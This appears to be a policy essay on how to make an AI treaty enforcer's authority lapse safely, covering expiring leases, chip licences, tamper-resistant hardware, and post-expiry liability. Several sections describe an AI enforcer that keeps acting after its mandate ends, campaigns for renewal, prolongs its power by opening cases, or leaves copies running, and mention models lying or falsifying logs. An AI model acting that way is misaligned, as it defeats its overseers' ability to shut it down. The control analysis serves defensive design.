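When an AI enforcer's mandate lapses, nothing inside its computers changes, so its passwords still open the same systems and its weapons still respond to its orders. Human officials usually stop work when a law expires because their salaries end and their colleagues would refuse to help them. These pressures may not stop an AI enforcer, which has no salary and whose colleagues may be copies of itself. Even human-run operations can continue after a law expires, as American surveillance did after Section 702 lapsed.

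The parties may not be able to stop the enforcer by sending it a command. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a device's owner controls which messages reach it and can block such a command. They conclude that a remote off-switch is reliable only if the device needs a permission that expires, so that the device stops unless someone renews the permission. Their proposal is for AI chips and is still a design. The other support for this method comes from file servers of the 1980s, other published designs, and calculations that use invented accident rates.

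### Legal terms and technical leases

A lease is a short technical permission that expires unless someone refreshes it. A mandate might last five years and each lease a few weeks. If the parties issued one permission for all five years and found a fault in the second year, only an emergency shutdown could stop the enforcer before the term ended. If they cut the legal term itself to a few weeks, they would have to repeat the renewal vote, with its bargaining and exposed period, many times a year.

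Suppose the parties approve a mandate that runs until 30 June 2035. Each government whose consent the treaty requires adds its digital signature to a certificate bearing that date. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, but anyone can check it. A joint office then signs a new lease every week, which lists the enforcer's powers and is valid for three weeks.

When the enforcer orders a bank to freeze an account, it attaches the current lease. The bank's software checks the signature, compares the dates with its own clock, and confirms that the lease covers freezing accounts. If any check fails, the software rejects the order. A missile launcher would run the same checks before accepting a launch order. If the office signs no new lease, every tool stops accepting orders within three weeks, even if nobody can reach the enforcer.

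The tools also reject any lease that ends after the date on the certificate. If the parties do not renew the mandate, the joint office cannot keep the enforcer working past 30 June 2035, whether by mistake or because a government pressures its staff.

During the term, the office needs the opposite rule, so the treaty should oblige it to keep signing unless one of a short list of emergencies has occurred. If any government could block the weekly signature whenever it liked, the five-year mandate would in practice last a few weeks, and the argument over who may refuse to renew would recur every week.

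### Leases in distributed computing

Computer scientists have used leases for decades. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced them to solve a problem with shared files. A workstation runs faster if it keeps its own copy of a file from a central server, but the copy goes out of date when someone else changes the original. Under a lease of, say, ten seconds, the server needs the workstation's approval to change the file during that time. If the workstation crashes and cannot answer, the server waits until the lease runs out and then makes the change.

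Gray and Cheriton also calculated how long a lease should last, using a record of real file use. With no lease, the workstation had to check with the server every time it read a file. A ten-second lease cut these checks by 90%, leaving the server's total traffic only 4.5% higher than with a lease that never expired. Longer leases saved little more and made everyone wait longer after a crash. An enforcer's lease would last far longer than ten seconds, but the same reasoning applies. With a fairly short lease, the parties don't have to approve each order separately, and they can still stop the enforcer soon after they find a fault.

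A server that restarts after a crash may have lost its record of which leases it granted. The simplest remedy is to wait the length of the longest lease it ever issued before allowing any changes. Parties that replace one AI enforcer with another should wait in the same way, because otherwise two enforcers could send conflicting orders to the same weapons.

These leases protect against crashes and lost messages, but they rely on the workstation to stop using its copy when the lease expires. An AI enforcer would be the leaseholder, and the parties may have stopped trusting it. The banks, customs offices and weapons that receive its orders must therefore check the lease themselves.

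### Expiring licences for AI chips

Several proposals would apply the same idea to the chips that run AI systems. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that work as temporary passwords for a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls such licences a pause button that governments or international bodies could use after the chips were in service. When an AI enforcer's mandate expired, its tools would reject its orders, and chip licences would add a second barrier by stopping its computers.

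*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives the most detailed design. A regulator signs a small file, the licence, which names one chip, carries a serial number, and allows a certain number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work). The chip checks that the signature is valid, that the licence is meant for it, and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the licence as used and counts down the cycles. When the count reaches zero, the chip stops computing unless it finds another licence.

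Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, enough to run a chip at two billion cycles a second for about 5.8 days. Over a five-year term, each chip might need more than 300 such licences. Petrie warns that current chips may have enough secure memory to record only tens or hundreds of used licences. With monthly licences, a chip would have to record only about 60, but a faulty enforcer could keep computing for longer after the regulator stopped signing.

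Some of the parts already exist. Nvidia's product documentation suggests that its H100 chip has the essential security features, because it verifies its firmware (basic software) before starting and rejects older versions. Petrie estimated in April 2024 that a firmware-based scheme could be in use within a year, and cited an estimate of two to four years for sturdier hardware. He warned that the firmware scheme would remain vulnerable to physical attack, although attacking thousands of chips this way might be difficult and expensive.

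### Tamper-proof devices and weekly signatures

Rival states would want something harder to tamper with. Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, in which a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and a second processor. The second processor monitors everything that enters and leaves the chip and can block forbidden work. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip.

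In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a device whose permissions would expire. A group of major states would all have to sign each new set of rules, which would last for perhaps three months. The first sets might last only one month so that engineers could fix bugs quickly. When a set expired, the device would lock down or fall back to more restrictive rules.

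This lets each signing state coerce the others by refusing to sign. This is most dangerous if a state has secretly freed its own chips from the mechanism, because its refusal would then disable only its rivals' chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of the signing states extend the existing rules when they cannot all agree on new ones. But some states might secretly extend the old rules after everyone had agreed to stricter ones. To prevent this, the signing devices could number each permission and make it impossible to issue two that conflict. The joint office could use the same method to avoid authorizing two enforcers at once.

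If two rival blocs cannot agree on a single processor, each could build its own, and the device would lock unless both gave the same result. The parties would also have to check the manufacturing. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if 1,000 devices are compromised, closely examining one device in a thousand gives a 63% chance of including at least one of them. An enforcer's weapons might need far fewer devices. If a state compromised 50 of them, the same sampling rate would have only a 5% chance of including one. The parties would have to examine about one device in twenty to raise that chance to 92%.

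Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, suggests a simpler rule in *d/acc* (2025). Large-scale AI hardware would need weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, to keep running. The signatures would apply to all devices at once, so nobody could switch off one country's hardware and leave the rest running. The purpose is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if AI becomes dangerous. Buterin would support the rule only if he were convinced that legal liability was not enough.

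An AI enforcer could use a similar rule for its own equipment, so that a government could not disable only the sensors watching its territory. But the enforcer should not depend on Buterin's global signatures, because a worldwide pause would then switch it off too, perhaps during an emergency when states most needed it.

In 2025, systems that rivals could trust were still only plans. Petrie and colleagues wrote that engineers would first have to solve several technical problems and that early versions might be less secure. One of the problems that matters most for an enforcer is ensuring that nobody can swap the device out of a weapon during a conflict, which they described as very difficult. Later that year, Scher and colleagues proposed that a coalition develop tamper-resistant controls on chips and that inspectors have continuing physical access in the meantime. An enforcer built in 2026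 would probably have to rely on inspectors and the expiring software credentials that companies already use.

### Accidental lapses

Short leases can also stop a sound enforcer by accident, for example if a key expires, a cable breaks, or the person who approves the signature is ill. Websites sometimes go down because someone forgot to renew a security certificate. An outage of even one afternoon would be unsafe for an enforcer that guards a border.

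Suppose the weekly renewal fails by accident 1% of the time and a single failure ends the enforcer's access to its tools. The chance of at least one accidental lapse is then about 41% over a year (1 − 0.99⁵²) and about 93% over a five-year term.

The parties can reduce this risk by making each lease last several weeks while still renewing it every week. The enforcer then loses its tools only if several renewals fail in a row. But if the parties find a fault and stop signing, the last lease takes longer to run out. The table assumes that renewal failures are independent and that a fault does 16 units of harm a year, as in the example used to choose the term.

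| Length of each lease | Yearly chance of accidental lapse | Most harm after the last signature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 41% | 0.3 |
| 2 weeks | 0.5% | 0.6 |
| 3 weeks | 0.005% | 0.9 |
| 4 weeks | 0.00005% | 1.2 |

If an accidental lapse does the parties 10 units of harm and they have a 5% chance each year of needing to stop a faulty enforcer, each extra week adds about 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 units to the expected yearly harm from faults. The second week reduces the expected yearly harm from accidental lapses by about 4 units, the third by 0.05, and the fourth by only 0.0005. Three weeks is therefore best, since a fourth would add more harm than it prevents.

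In practice, however, failures are often connected, and a war or a cyberattack could prevent several renewals in a row. If there is a 2% chance each year of an outage that outlasts a four-week lease, the annual chance of an accidental lapse is at least 2%, about 40,000 times the figure in the table. The danger is greater if a violator can cause the outage, so the treaty should forbid interference with the signing office and punish it like any other violation.

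Longer leases are a poor remedy for connected failures, because they would have to last for months. Several signing offices in different countries, with separate communications, would be better. If the enforcer needs signatures from all three of Buterin's bodies and each independently fails to sign in 1% of weeks, one-week leases have a 79% chance of lapsing accidentally at least once a year. If any two signatures are enough, the chance is about 1.5%. The parties could also let officials deliver a lease by hand when networks are down, since chips can accept licences delivered in person as well as online.

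### The order in which powers switch off

The parties can give each of the enforcer's powers its own lease. The most harmful powers should have the shortest leases, and the enforcer should keep the harmless ones longest because the parties will need its records.

| Power | Length of lease | When the mandate expires |
|---|---|---|
| Using weapons | 2 weeks | Ends immediately |
| Imposing economic sanctions | 3 weeks | Ends immediately |
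| Monitoring and inspection | 8 weeks | Continues briefly if the treaty allows a handover |
| Storing records and answering the parties' questions | None | Continues until the parties have taken over the records |

A two-week lease on weapons still has a 0.5% yearly chance of lapsing by accident, which may be too high for a state that has disbanded its army. If any two of three signing offices can renew the lease, the chance falls to about one in 200,000, assuming the offices fail independently. The parties should not switch weapons off weeks before the mandate expires as a precaution, because that would lengthen the period in which states are exposed.

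A tool should accept an order only if the enforcer can finish the action before the lease ends. If a naval blockade would last ten days and the lease has six days left, the ships should wait for the next lease. The enforcer's machines also need a safe way to stop when the lease ends. A patrol drone that shut down in flight could fall on a town, so its fallback rules should let it return to base and do nothing else.

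Petrie and colleagues call such fallback rules a baseline ruleset. They warn that engineers could not reliably force owners to update these rules, so any bug might be permanent. An enforcer's fallback rules should therefore be few and simple enough to test thoroughly before installation.

### Copies and sub-agents

An AI enforcer would probably run as many copies and hand some of its work to smaller AI agents. Each copy and agent needs its own permission, tied to a particular device. Petrie's chip licences each name a single chip because otherwise one licence could run thousands of chips.

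A permission that the enforcer gives an agent must not outlast the enforcer's own lease. Suppose the lease ends on Friday, and on Thursday the enforcer gives an agent a one-week permission to inspect bank transfers. The agent would keep working for six days after the enforcer had stopped. If that agent could also issue one-week permissions, and so could every agent after it, the chain might never end. The tools should therefore trace every permission back to the lease that the joint office signed, and reject the permission once that lease has expired. An agent should also never receive a power that the enforcer lacks.

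The enforcer's weights need similar protection, since anyone with a copy could run the system elsewhere. In the flexHEG design, devices can encrypt weights so that only specified devices can read them, and can log every transfer. When the mandate expires, inspectors could compare the log with the machines they find. The enforcer could not use a missing machine to control tools that still checked leases, but the parties should find the machine before they declare the shutdown complete.

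### Trusted clocks and computing budgets

A lease depends on clocks that agree. Gray and Cheriton explain that a slow clock is dangerous in a leaseholder because the holder keeps using a lease that has expired, whereas a fast clock only makes it ask for renewal too early. For an enforcer, the clocks that matter are the ones in its tools. If a launcher's clock runs 1% slow, a two-week lease lasts more than three hours too long.

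Gray and Cheriton's workstations stop using a lease slightly early to allow for differences between clocks. An enforcer's tools could do the same, and a one-hour margin would shorten a three-week lease by only about 0.2%. Ordinary clocks drift by much less than an hour in three weeks, so tampering is a greater danger than drift. Each tool could compare several clocks and reject orders if the clocks disagree, although this would cause some accidental lapses.

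A licence that limits computation does not need an accurate calendar, because a chip can count its own cycles. But such a licence has no fixed end date. If an operator runs Petrie's example chip at half speed, the licence lasts 11.6 days instead of 5.8. An owner could also save unused licences and keep running chips after the regulator had stopped issuing new ones. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before signing more.

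A budget based on the amount of work done has the opposite weakness during a crisis. If the parties give the enforcer enough computation for three normal weeks and its workload rises sevenfold, the budget runs out in three days. The enforcer's authority should therefore end on a set date. A computing budget is more useful as an alarm, because an unexpected rise in activity may mean the system is doing something outside its mandate.

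### What the enforcer must be trained to do

Leases control only the tools that check them. After its mandate expired, the enforcer could still talk to officials, and a bug might leave one of its tools working. The parties therefore need an enforcer that would stop even if nothing forced it to. Forethought's paper on lock-in makes a similar distinction, describing AI institutions that pursue a goal until either something external stops them or their own values lead them to stop.

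Developers should train the enforcer to recognize that an expired mandate gives it no authority, however serious the violation it is dealing with. If it cannot confirm that the parties have renewed the mandate, it should assume that they have not. It should then start no new action, hand over its records, and report accurately which copies of itself are still running. An agent of the kind that *Treaty-Following AI* describes could treat the end date as another treaty limit on its actions.

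The enforcer also should not seek renewal. It may answer questions about its rulings, but it should not campaign for another term, bargain with governments, or time its rulings to influence the vote. If developers reward a system for every violation it prevents, they may accidentally teach it to favour anything that keeps it in power, since it cannot prevent violations after its mandate ends. They could instead reward it only for enforcing the treaty while it has authority, and include many training cases in which the mandate expires during a serious violation and the right response is to stop.

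Current evidence gives little reason to rely on this training alone. Scher and colleagues note that an automated process sets a model's weights, and that nobody can adjust them by hand to give the model a particular goal. They also cite models that lied to users or exploited flaws in their tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. Their institute wants to halt the race to superintelligence, so they have a reason to emphasize such failures. But agents also tried to falsify logs during the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Forethought's paper is more hopeful that researchers could solve the problem with enough time and effort, but it also said in 2023 that they had not yet done so.

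Teaching a model to stop on a date may be easier than teaching it good judgment in general, because it is usually clear whether the date has passed. But the evidence about lying and exploiting flaws does not show how often a model would act on a permission it knew had expired. Reviewers could test this by giving the enforcer invented cases in which its mandate has ended, a violation is under way, and a tool still accepts its orders.

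Even a perfect test record would leave some doubt that the enforcer will stop when its mandate expires. An enforcer that wrongly kept acting 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing 300 such tests without a mistake, and it might behave better than usual if it recognized them as tests. With 1,000 copies running on the expiry date, a 1% failure rate would leave about ten still trying to act. Copies of the same model may share the same fault, in which case all 1,000 might continue.

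## Keeping violators liable across an expiry date

If a state breaks the treaty shortly before the enforcer's mandate expires, it may never face the sanction. The parties can decide on renewal earlier, or they can have someone punish old violations after the mandate lapses. Most of these remedies also make a faulty enforcer harder to remove. The estimates of their drawbacks rest on invented numbers, and the evidence of how they work comes from institutions run by people.

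With the earlier numbers, a state gains 50 from a violation and faces an expected sanction of 0.8 × 100 = 80. If the mandate has a 40% chance of renewal, the expected sanction in the exposed period falls to 32, which is less than the gain, so the state violates.

### Renewing early

Suppose a five-year mandate ends in month 60, the enforcer needs nine months to punish a violation, and the parties vote on renewal in month 50. The enforcer can still punish any violation committed before the vote. If the parties renew, the expected sanction stays at 80, even for violations in the last nine months of the original term. If they refuse, everyone knows the mandate will lapse, and nothing deters violations in those nine months.

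Whether the early vote helps depends on how likely renewal is. At a 40% chance, a vote on the last day leaves states undeterred for nine months in every term. An early vote leaves them undeterred only when the parties refuse to renew, which averages 5.4 months a term. At a 70% chance, the prospect of renewal deters states until the last day, since 56 is more than 50. An early vote would then do harm, because 30% of the time the parties would refuse and states would know in advance that the mandate was going to lapse.

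The argument for voting early on renewal is stronger when renewal needs the violator's consent, because an early vote comes before the state has cheated and so before it has a reason to block renewal.

The drawback is that the parties decide on less evidence. If a fault appears in month 52, the enforcer already has a mandate until month 120. Even if the parties refuse renewal in time, the mandate runs for ten months after the vote, so a fault that only a lapse can remove does harm for ten months longer. Assuming, as before, a 5% yearly chance of a fault and 16 units of harm a year, this raises the expected yearly loss from 4 units to about 4.7. The parties could keep a right to reopen the decision, but a violator could use that right to escape liability. A court should therefore have to confirm the fault before the parties vote again.

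### Rolling terms

A rolling mandate has a minimum period left to run for as long as the parties keep extending it. For example, if it starts at three years and the parties agree every year to add another, at least two years always remain. If they stop agreeing, the enforcer continues for two more years and can punish violations committed in the first 15 months of that period. States then face only one period in which violations come too late to be punished, at the end of the whole mandate, instead of one in every term.

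Under the rolling mandate, a fault lasts on average half a year until the next vote and two more years until the mandate lapses. The total of 2.5 years is the same as under a five-year term with a vote at the end. But the parties vote five times as often, which adds cost and gives each party five times as many chances to demand concessions. If every vote cost the full 10 units of a renewal, the parties would pay 10 units a year instead of 2. The rolling mandate costs less only if they can get each annual vote below 2 units, perhaps by renewing the existing terms and negotiating changes separately. They also need an emergency shutdown for serious faults, because they cannot end the mandate in less than two years.

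The two years' notice in the Washington Naval Treaty worked similarly. Many agreements allow a much faster exit. Finke cites a sample of 86 agreements in which a four-month notice period is at the 28th percentile, so roughly a quarter let a party leave within about that time. A state could break such an agreement, give notice the same day and leave before a nine-month case ended.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has an unusual safeguard against states timing their exit to escape its rules. Withdrawal takes 12 months, but a state that is in an armed conflict at the end of that period stays bound until the conflict ends. No state with nuclear weapons has signed the treaty and no party has tried to leave, so the rule is untested. An AI enforcer's mandate could similarly continue past its expiry date for any state with a pending case against it. The enforcer could then prolong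 its own power by opening cases, so an outside court should have to approve each extension, and the enforcer's founding treaty should limit how long extensions can last.

### Staggered expiry

The parties can also have the enforcer's powers expire at different times. Suppose they split the sanction into a trade suspension worth 50 and an asset freeze worth 50, with expiry dates two and a half years apart. When the power to suspend trade is about to expire, the power to freeze assets still has years to run. The expected sanction is then 0.8 × (50 + 50q), where q is the chance that the parties renew the trade power. At q = 0.4 this is 56, and the state complies. Splitting the sanction lowers the chance of renewal needed for deterrence from 0.625 to 0.25.

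This protects only the period before a lapse. If the trade power ends, the asset freeze alone carries an expected loss of 40, which is too little to deter a violation. Each half would have to exceed 62.5 to deter by itself.

Staggering lets the parties take away a power that the enforcer misuses and keep the rest. Ending the whole enforcer takes longer, because after the parties refuse to renew one power, the other stays in force for two and a half more years. Staggering also works badly for powers that depend on each other. An enforcer can't punish violations it has no power to detect, and without the power to punish, it can only report them. If monitoring, judging and sanctioning each have an independent 90% chance of renewal, the chance that all three are renewed is only 73%.

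The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which hears appeals in trade disputes, had staggered terms of this interdependent kind. Its seven members served four-year terms, renewable once, according to WTO's *Appellate Body*, and it needed three of them to hear an appeal. The United States has blocked new appointments since 2017, according to RFD News' *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*. By December 2019 fewer than three members remained, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Appellate Body*. Other governments had two years' warning, but the United States was still able to stop the body from hearing appeals by keeping seats empty, without winning a vote to abolish it.

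### What remained after New START

The parts of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, also stopped at different times, though nobody planned this. The treaty allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the caps. The limits lasted about six years longer than the inspections, so in the model's terms, the chance of catching a violation had probably fallen long before the treaty expired.

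The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no binding limits or inspection rights. The expiry also ended a system of notifications about the movement of nuclear weapons. The two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 of these notifications, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026). Russia's Foreign Ministry said it assumed the parties were "no longer bound by any obligations" under the treaty, as The Independent's *The last US-Russia nuclear pact expires* reported.

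Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump wanted a new treaty instead and said the two countries should not extend one that was "being grossly violated". After the treaty expired, its commission could no longer examine that accusation.

Informal promises did little to fill the gap. In February, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After those six months, the United States and Russia had neither arms control nor a dialogue about it, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. In November, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China,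 Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

New START had no outside enforcer, so its end is weak evidence about states that wait out a punishment. It is better evidence of what rivals keep in place when a treaty has no provisions for the period after it expires. The parties to an AI enforcer's mandate could agree in advance to continue notifications and human inspections for two years after the mandate lapses. This would preserve evidence of old violations, and it would barely reduce the parties' ability to correct the enforcer, because it gives the enforcer no power.

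### Liability that outlives the mandate

States usually remain responsible for breaches they committed before a treaty ended. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, ending a treaty does not affect rights and obligations that its execution created while it was in force, unless the parties agree otherwise. But once the enforcer's mandate lapses, it can no longer prove the breach or collect the penalty. A survival clause, which keeps certain obligations in force after an agreement ends, can name someone else to do both.

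If r is the probability that someone collects the sanction after a lapse, the violation no longer pays when

(q + (1 − q)r)pS > g

With g = 50, p = 0.8 and S = 100, the part in brackets must exceed 0.625. At q = 0.4, r must therefore exceed 0.225/0.6, or about 0.38.

| Chance of renewal (q) | Chance of collection needed after a lapse (r) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
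| 0.6 | 0.06 |

Keeping violators liable after expiry works even when everyone expects the mandate to lapse, whereas a heavier sanction that ends with the mandate does not. But r is smaller than it may seem, because several steps must all succeed. If the evidence survives with probability 0.9, a court then rules with probability 0.8, and the violator then pays with probability 0.6, r is 0.43, which is enough at q = 0.4 but not at q = 0.2.

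A late ruling may also bring a weaker remedy. After French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in New Zealand in 1985, France agreed to keep two of them on a Pacific island for three years. Both left early. Arbitrators ruled in 1990, after the three years had passed. They found that France had broken the agreement but would not order it to send the agents back, because the obligation had ended. They recommended that France pay $2 million into a fund for friendly relations between the two countries.

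The best-known survival clauses are in investment treaties, and they commonly protect existing foreign investments for 10 to 20 years after a treaty ends. Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty in 2016, but the treaty protects investments made before then for another 20 years. The British oil company Rockhopper brought a claim in 2017 after Italy refused it an offshore licence, and won about €190 million in 2022. An annulment committee cancelled the award in 2025, so Italy's continued liability did not lead to quick payment.

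These clauses also cover what a government does after the treaty ends, so a country that considers the treaty a mistake may remain bound by it for two more decades. An AI enforcer's mandate needs only a narrower clause, covering violations from before the lapse. The parties could still agree to cancel that clause, as 23 members of the European Union did in 2020 when they agreed to end the investment treaties among themselves, including the survival clauses. The investors who lost protection had no vote, but the victim of a violation under an enforcer's mandate would usually be a party and could refuse to cancel the clause.

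### Investigations that continued after their law expired

The US independent counsel law let a court appoint prosecutors from outside the Justice Department to investigate senior officials. It expired in December 1992, Congress revived it in June 1994, and it expired for good in June 1999. According to the U.S. Code's *Termination of effect of chapter* (2020), the law stayed in effect after it expired for pending matters that "in the judgment of such counsel" required it, until the counsel decided they were complete.

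This stopped officials from escaping an investigation by waiting for the law to expire, but some investigations then went on for years. One counsel, David Barrett, had been investigating Henry Cisneros, a former housing secretary, since 1995. Cisneros pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in 1999 and received a presidential pardon in 2001. Barrett's final report appeared in January 2006, more than six years after the law expired.

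An AI enforcer should not have the same discretion, because it could stay in power by never closing a case. A court could instead list the surviving cases on the day the mandate lapses and give a different body, say, two years to finish them.

The American clause also covered only matters already before a counsel. A clause that narrow would miss many secret violations. At the earlier 5% monthly chance of discovery, a hidden weapons project that starts six months before the lapse has only about a 26% chance of being discovered before it. The mandate's clause should therefore cover every violation from before the lapse, if someone brings the evidence within a fixed period. A longer period catches more violators, but it also keeps states under suspicion for longer on evidence that the enforcer may have collected badly.

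### Deposits

A violator may refuse to pay once the enforcer's mandate has expired. To prevent this, each party could deposit assets with a neutral holder when it signs the treaty. The holder would return them three years after the mandate ended, unless a court had found by then that the party broke the treaty during the mandate.

At q = 0.4, possible renewal creates an expected sanction of 32, which is 18 less than the gain from violating. If a court would rule on 90% of the violations that the enforcer had caught, the deposit D adds 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × D to the expected sanction, so D must exceed about 42 to cover the shortfall. If everyone expects a lapse, D must exceed about 69.

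These sums are close to the entire gain from the violation. A government might deposit enough to cover the profit from an illegal tariff, but it seems unlikely to deposit the value of a disputed province. Whoever holds the deposit also has to be trustworthy. The EU's freeze on Russian central bank assets shows that governments can keep another state's money out of its reach for years.

Deposits make false findings more dangerous, since a wrongly accused state cannot protect itself by refusing to pay. The accuser should not receive the money, because it would profit from a bad ruling. A state's vote on renewal should also have no effect on its deposit, since a state that would lose money by voting no might vote to keep a faulty enforcer.

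### A successor for open cases

Surviving liability and deposits both depend on a body that can decide old cases. The WTO has had no body able to hear appeals since December 2019. A panel ruling does not take effect until any appeal is over, so a member that loses can block the ruling indefinitely by appealing, which trade lawyers call "appealing into the void."

Counts of these appeals differ. The WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) reports that appeals in 25 disputes were pending at the end of 2022. Wikipedia's *Appellate Body* attributes to the WTO a count of 32 by April 2025. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the director of the WTO's legal affairs division gave a figure of 25, without making clear what period it covered, and said there had been four in the past year. Some counts may include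 appeals that were already waiting when the body stopped, or leave out disputes that the parties later settled. The United States, which blocks the appointments, filed such an appeal itself after losing a case about clean-energy tax credits, according to RFD News.

The rest of the system kept working. Many losing governments chose not to appeal, so the rulings could proceed. *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that members had brought 55 new cases between the start of the paralysis and October 2026. In the model's terms, r stayed well above zero. But governments decide case by case whether to appeal into the void, and they are most likely to do so when compliance would be expensive. Deterrence is therefore probably weakest for the most valuable violations.

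Nineteen WTO members announced a substitute for the Appellate Body in April 2020, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) (Pahis, 2024, *Appeals after the Appellate Body*). They promised to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators for as long as the Appellate Body could not hear them. By March 2026 the MPIA had 61 members, according to *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*. In a joint statement that month, its members said the arrangement let them resolve disputes with one another without appeals into the void (Global Affairs Canada, 2026).

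The arbitrators have decided few cases. Their first award, in 2022, concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries from the EU, and another in July 2025 concerned Chinese court orders in patent disputes. The arrangement may still be working, since governments have less reason to appeal merely for delay when they expect the appeal to be decided. But the United States has not joined, and nobody can make it use the arbitrators, because a substitute created after a breakdown binds only the governments that agree to it then.

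Some other members passed laws that let them impose sanctions when the losing side appeals to a body that can no longer hear the case, according to the law firm Freshfields. These laws make it more likely that a violator is punished, but the winning side chooses and carries out the punishment, which is the kind of self-help that an AI enforcer is supposed to replace.

The parties to an AI enforcer's mandate should therefore name a successor before they sign, while nobody knows who will need it, rather than hope that a body like the OPCW will be available. They should also decide what happens to a ruling when no appeal body exists. If the ruling stands, a violator gains nothing by disabling the appeal body, but wrong rulings also go uncorrected. At a session in October 2026, WTO members discussed making panel reports final, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional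 duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

Unlike most of the other remedies, a successor makes correction easier, because the parties can dismiss a faulty enforcer without abandoning its open cases. The successor must run on a different AI model, or it may repeat the same mistakes. It also needs its own closing date. *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* suggests that the MPIA, which its members designed as a stopgap, may be becoming permanent as more WTO members join. A successor with power over new violations could become a second enforcer whose mandate the parties had never debated.

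### When the enforcer itself was at fault

Keeping violators liable after a mandate expires is hardest to justify when the mandate lapsed because the enforcer was unreliable. Suppose the enforcer judged 100 cases in its last two years, 50 of which were real violations. It identified 40 of them but also found against 10 states that had complied, so 80% of its 50 findings against states were right. The parties would let 40 violators escape if they cancelled all 50 findings, and would punish 10 innocent states if they enforced them all.

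They could instead have human examiners decide the 50 cases again from the original evidence. If the examiners are right nine times in ten, they will uphold about 36 of the 40 correct findings and one of the 10 false ones. Suppose the parties collect half of the upheld penalties. For a violator that the enforcer caught, r is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, still above the 0.38 needed at q = 0.4. For a state that the enforcer wrongly condemned, the chance of paying after a lapse is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%.

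A survival clause should preserve the claim and the evidence but treat the enforcer's finding only as an accusation. Proving the violation then requires evidence that does not depend on the enforcer, such as the sealed copies that each party received during the term, satellite images or bank records. If the only evidence came from sensors that the enforcer controlled, and reviewers cannot rule out tampering, the examiners should drop the case, even though some violators will go free as a result.

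The right to a new examination should not depend on why the mandate lapsed. Otherwise violators and their allies would have a reason to blame the lapse on faults in the enforcer. The parties might also never agree on why it lapsed. On 24 November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 WTO members, proposed for the 102nd time that they start filling the Appellate Body's seats. The United States refused again. It said the body had created new rights and obligations that members had never accepted, and recalled 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The proposal's supporters still want the body to operate fully during reform talks. A treaty could avoid this argument by giving every state with an unpaid penalty six months to ask for a new examination. Nearly all would ask, so the parties would need to pay for enough examiners in advance.

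The old enforcer should not finish its own cases, even if that would be quicker. Appellate Body members sometimes continued to work on appeals after their terms had ended, and METI, Japan's trade ministry, lists this among the American complaints against the body. The practice kept cases moving, but it gave the United States, the body's strongest critic, another reason to say that the body ignored its limits. An AI enforcer that went on judging states after they had refused to renew it would provoke a much more serious version of this complaint.

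The enforcer's interpretations of the treaty may also outlast its mandate without anyone deciding that they should. WTO panels still treat the Appellate Body's case law as implicitly authoritative, according to IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing*. That makes later rulings more predictable, but if an AI enforcer lost its mandate for misreading a clause, a successor that followed its precedents would repeat the error. The successor should interpret the disputed clause anew and consult the old rulings only for their reasoning.

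Some penalties will already have taken effect. The parties can refund a fine from a reserve fund and lift an asset freeze, but they cannot restore all the trade that a company lost during a suspension or undo an attack on a missile factory. A new examination after the lapse is therefore an adequate safeguard only for reversible sanctions. For the others, human examiners would have to confirm the violation before the enforcer acted, and their review would lengthen the exposed period.
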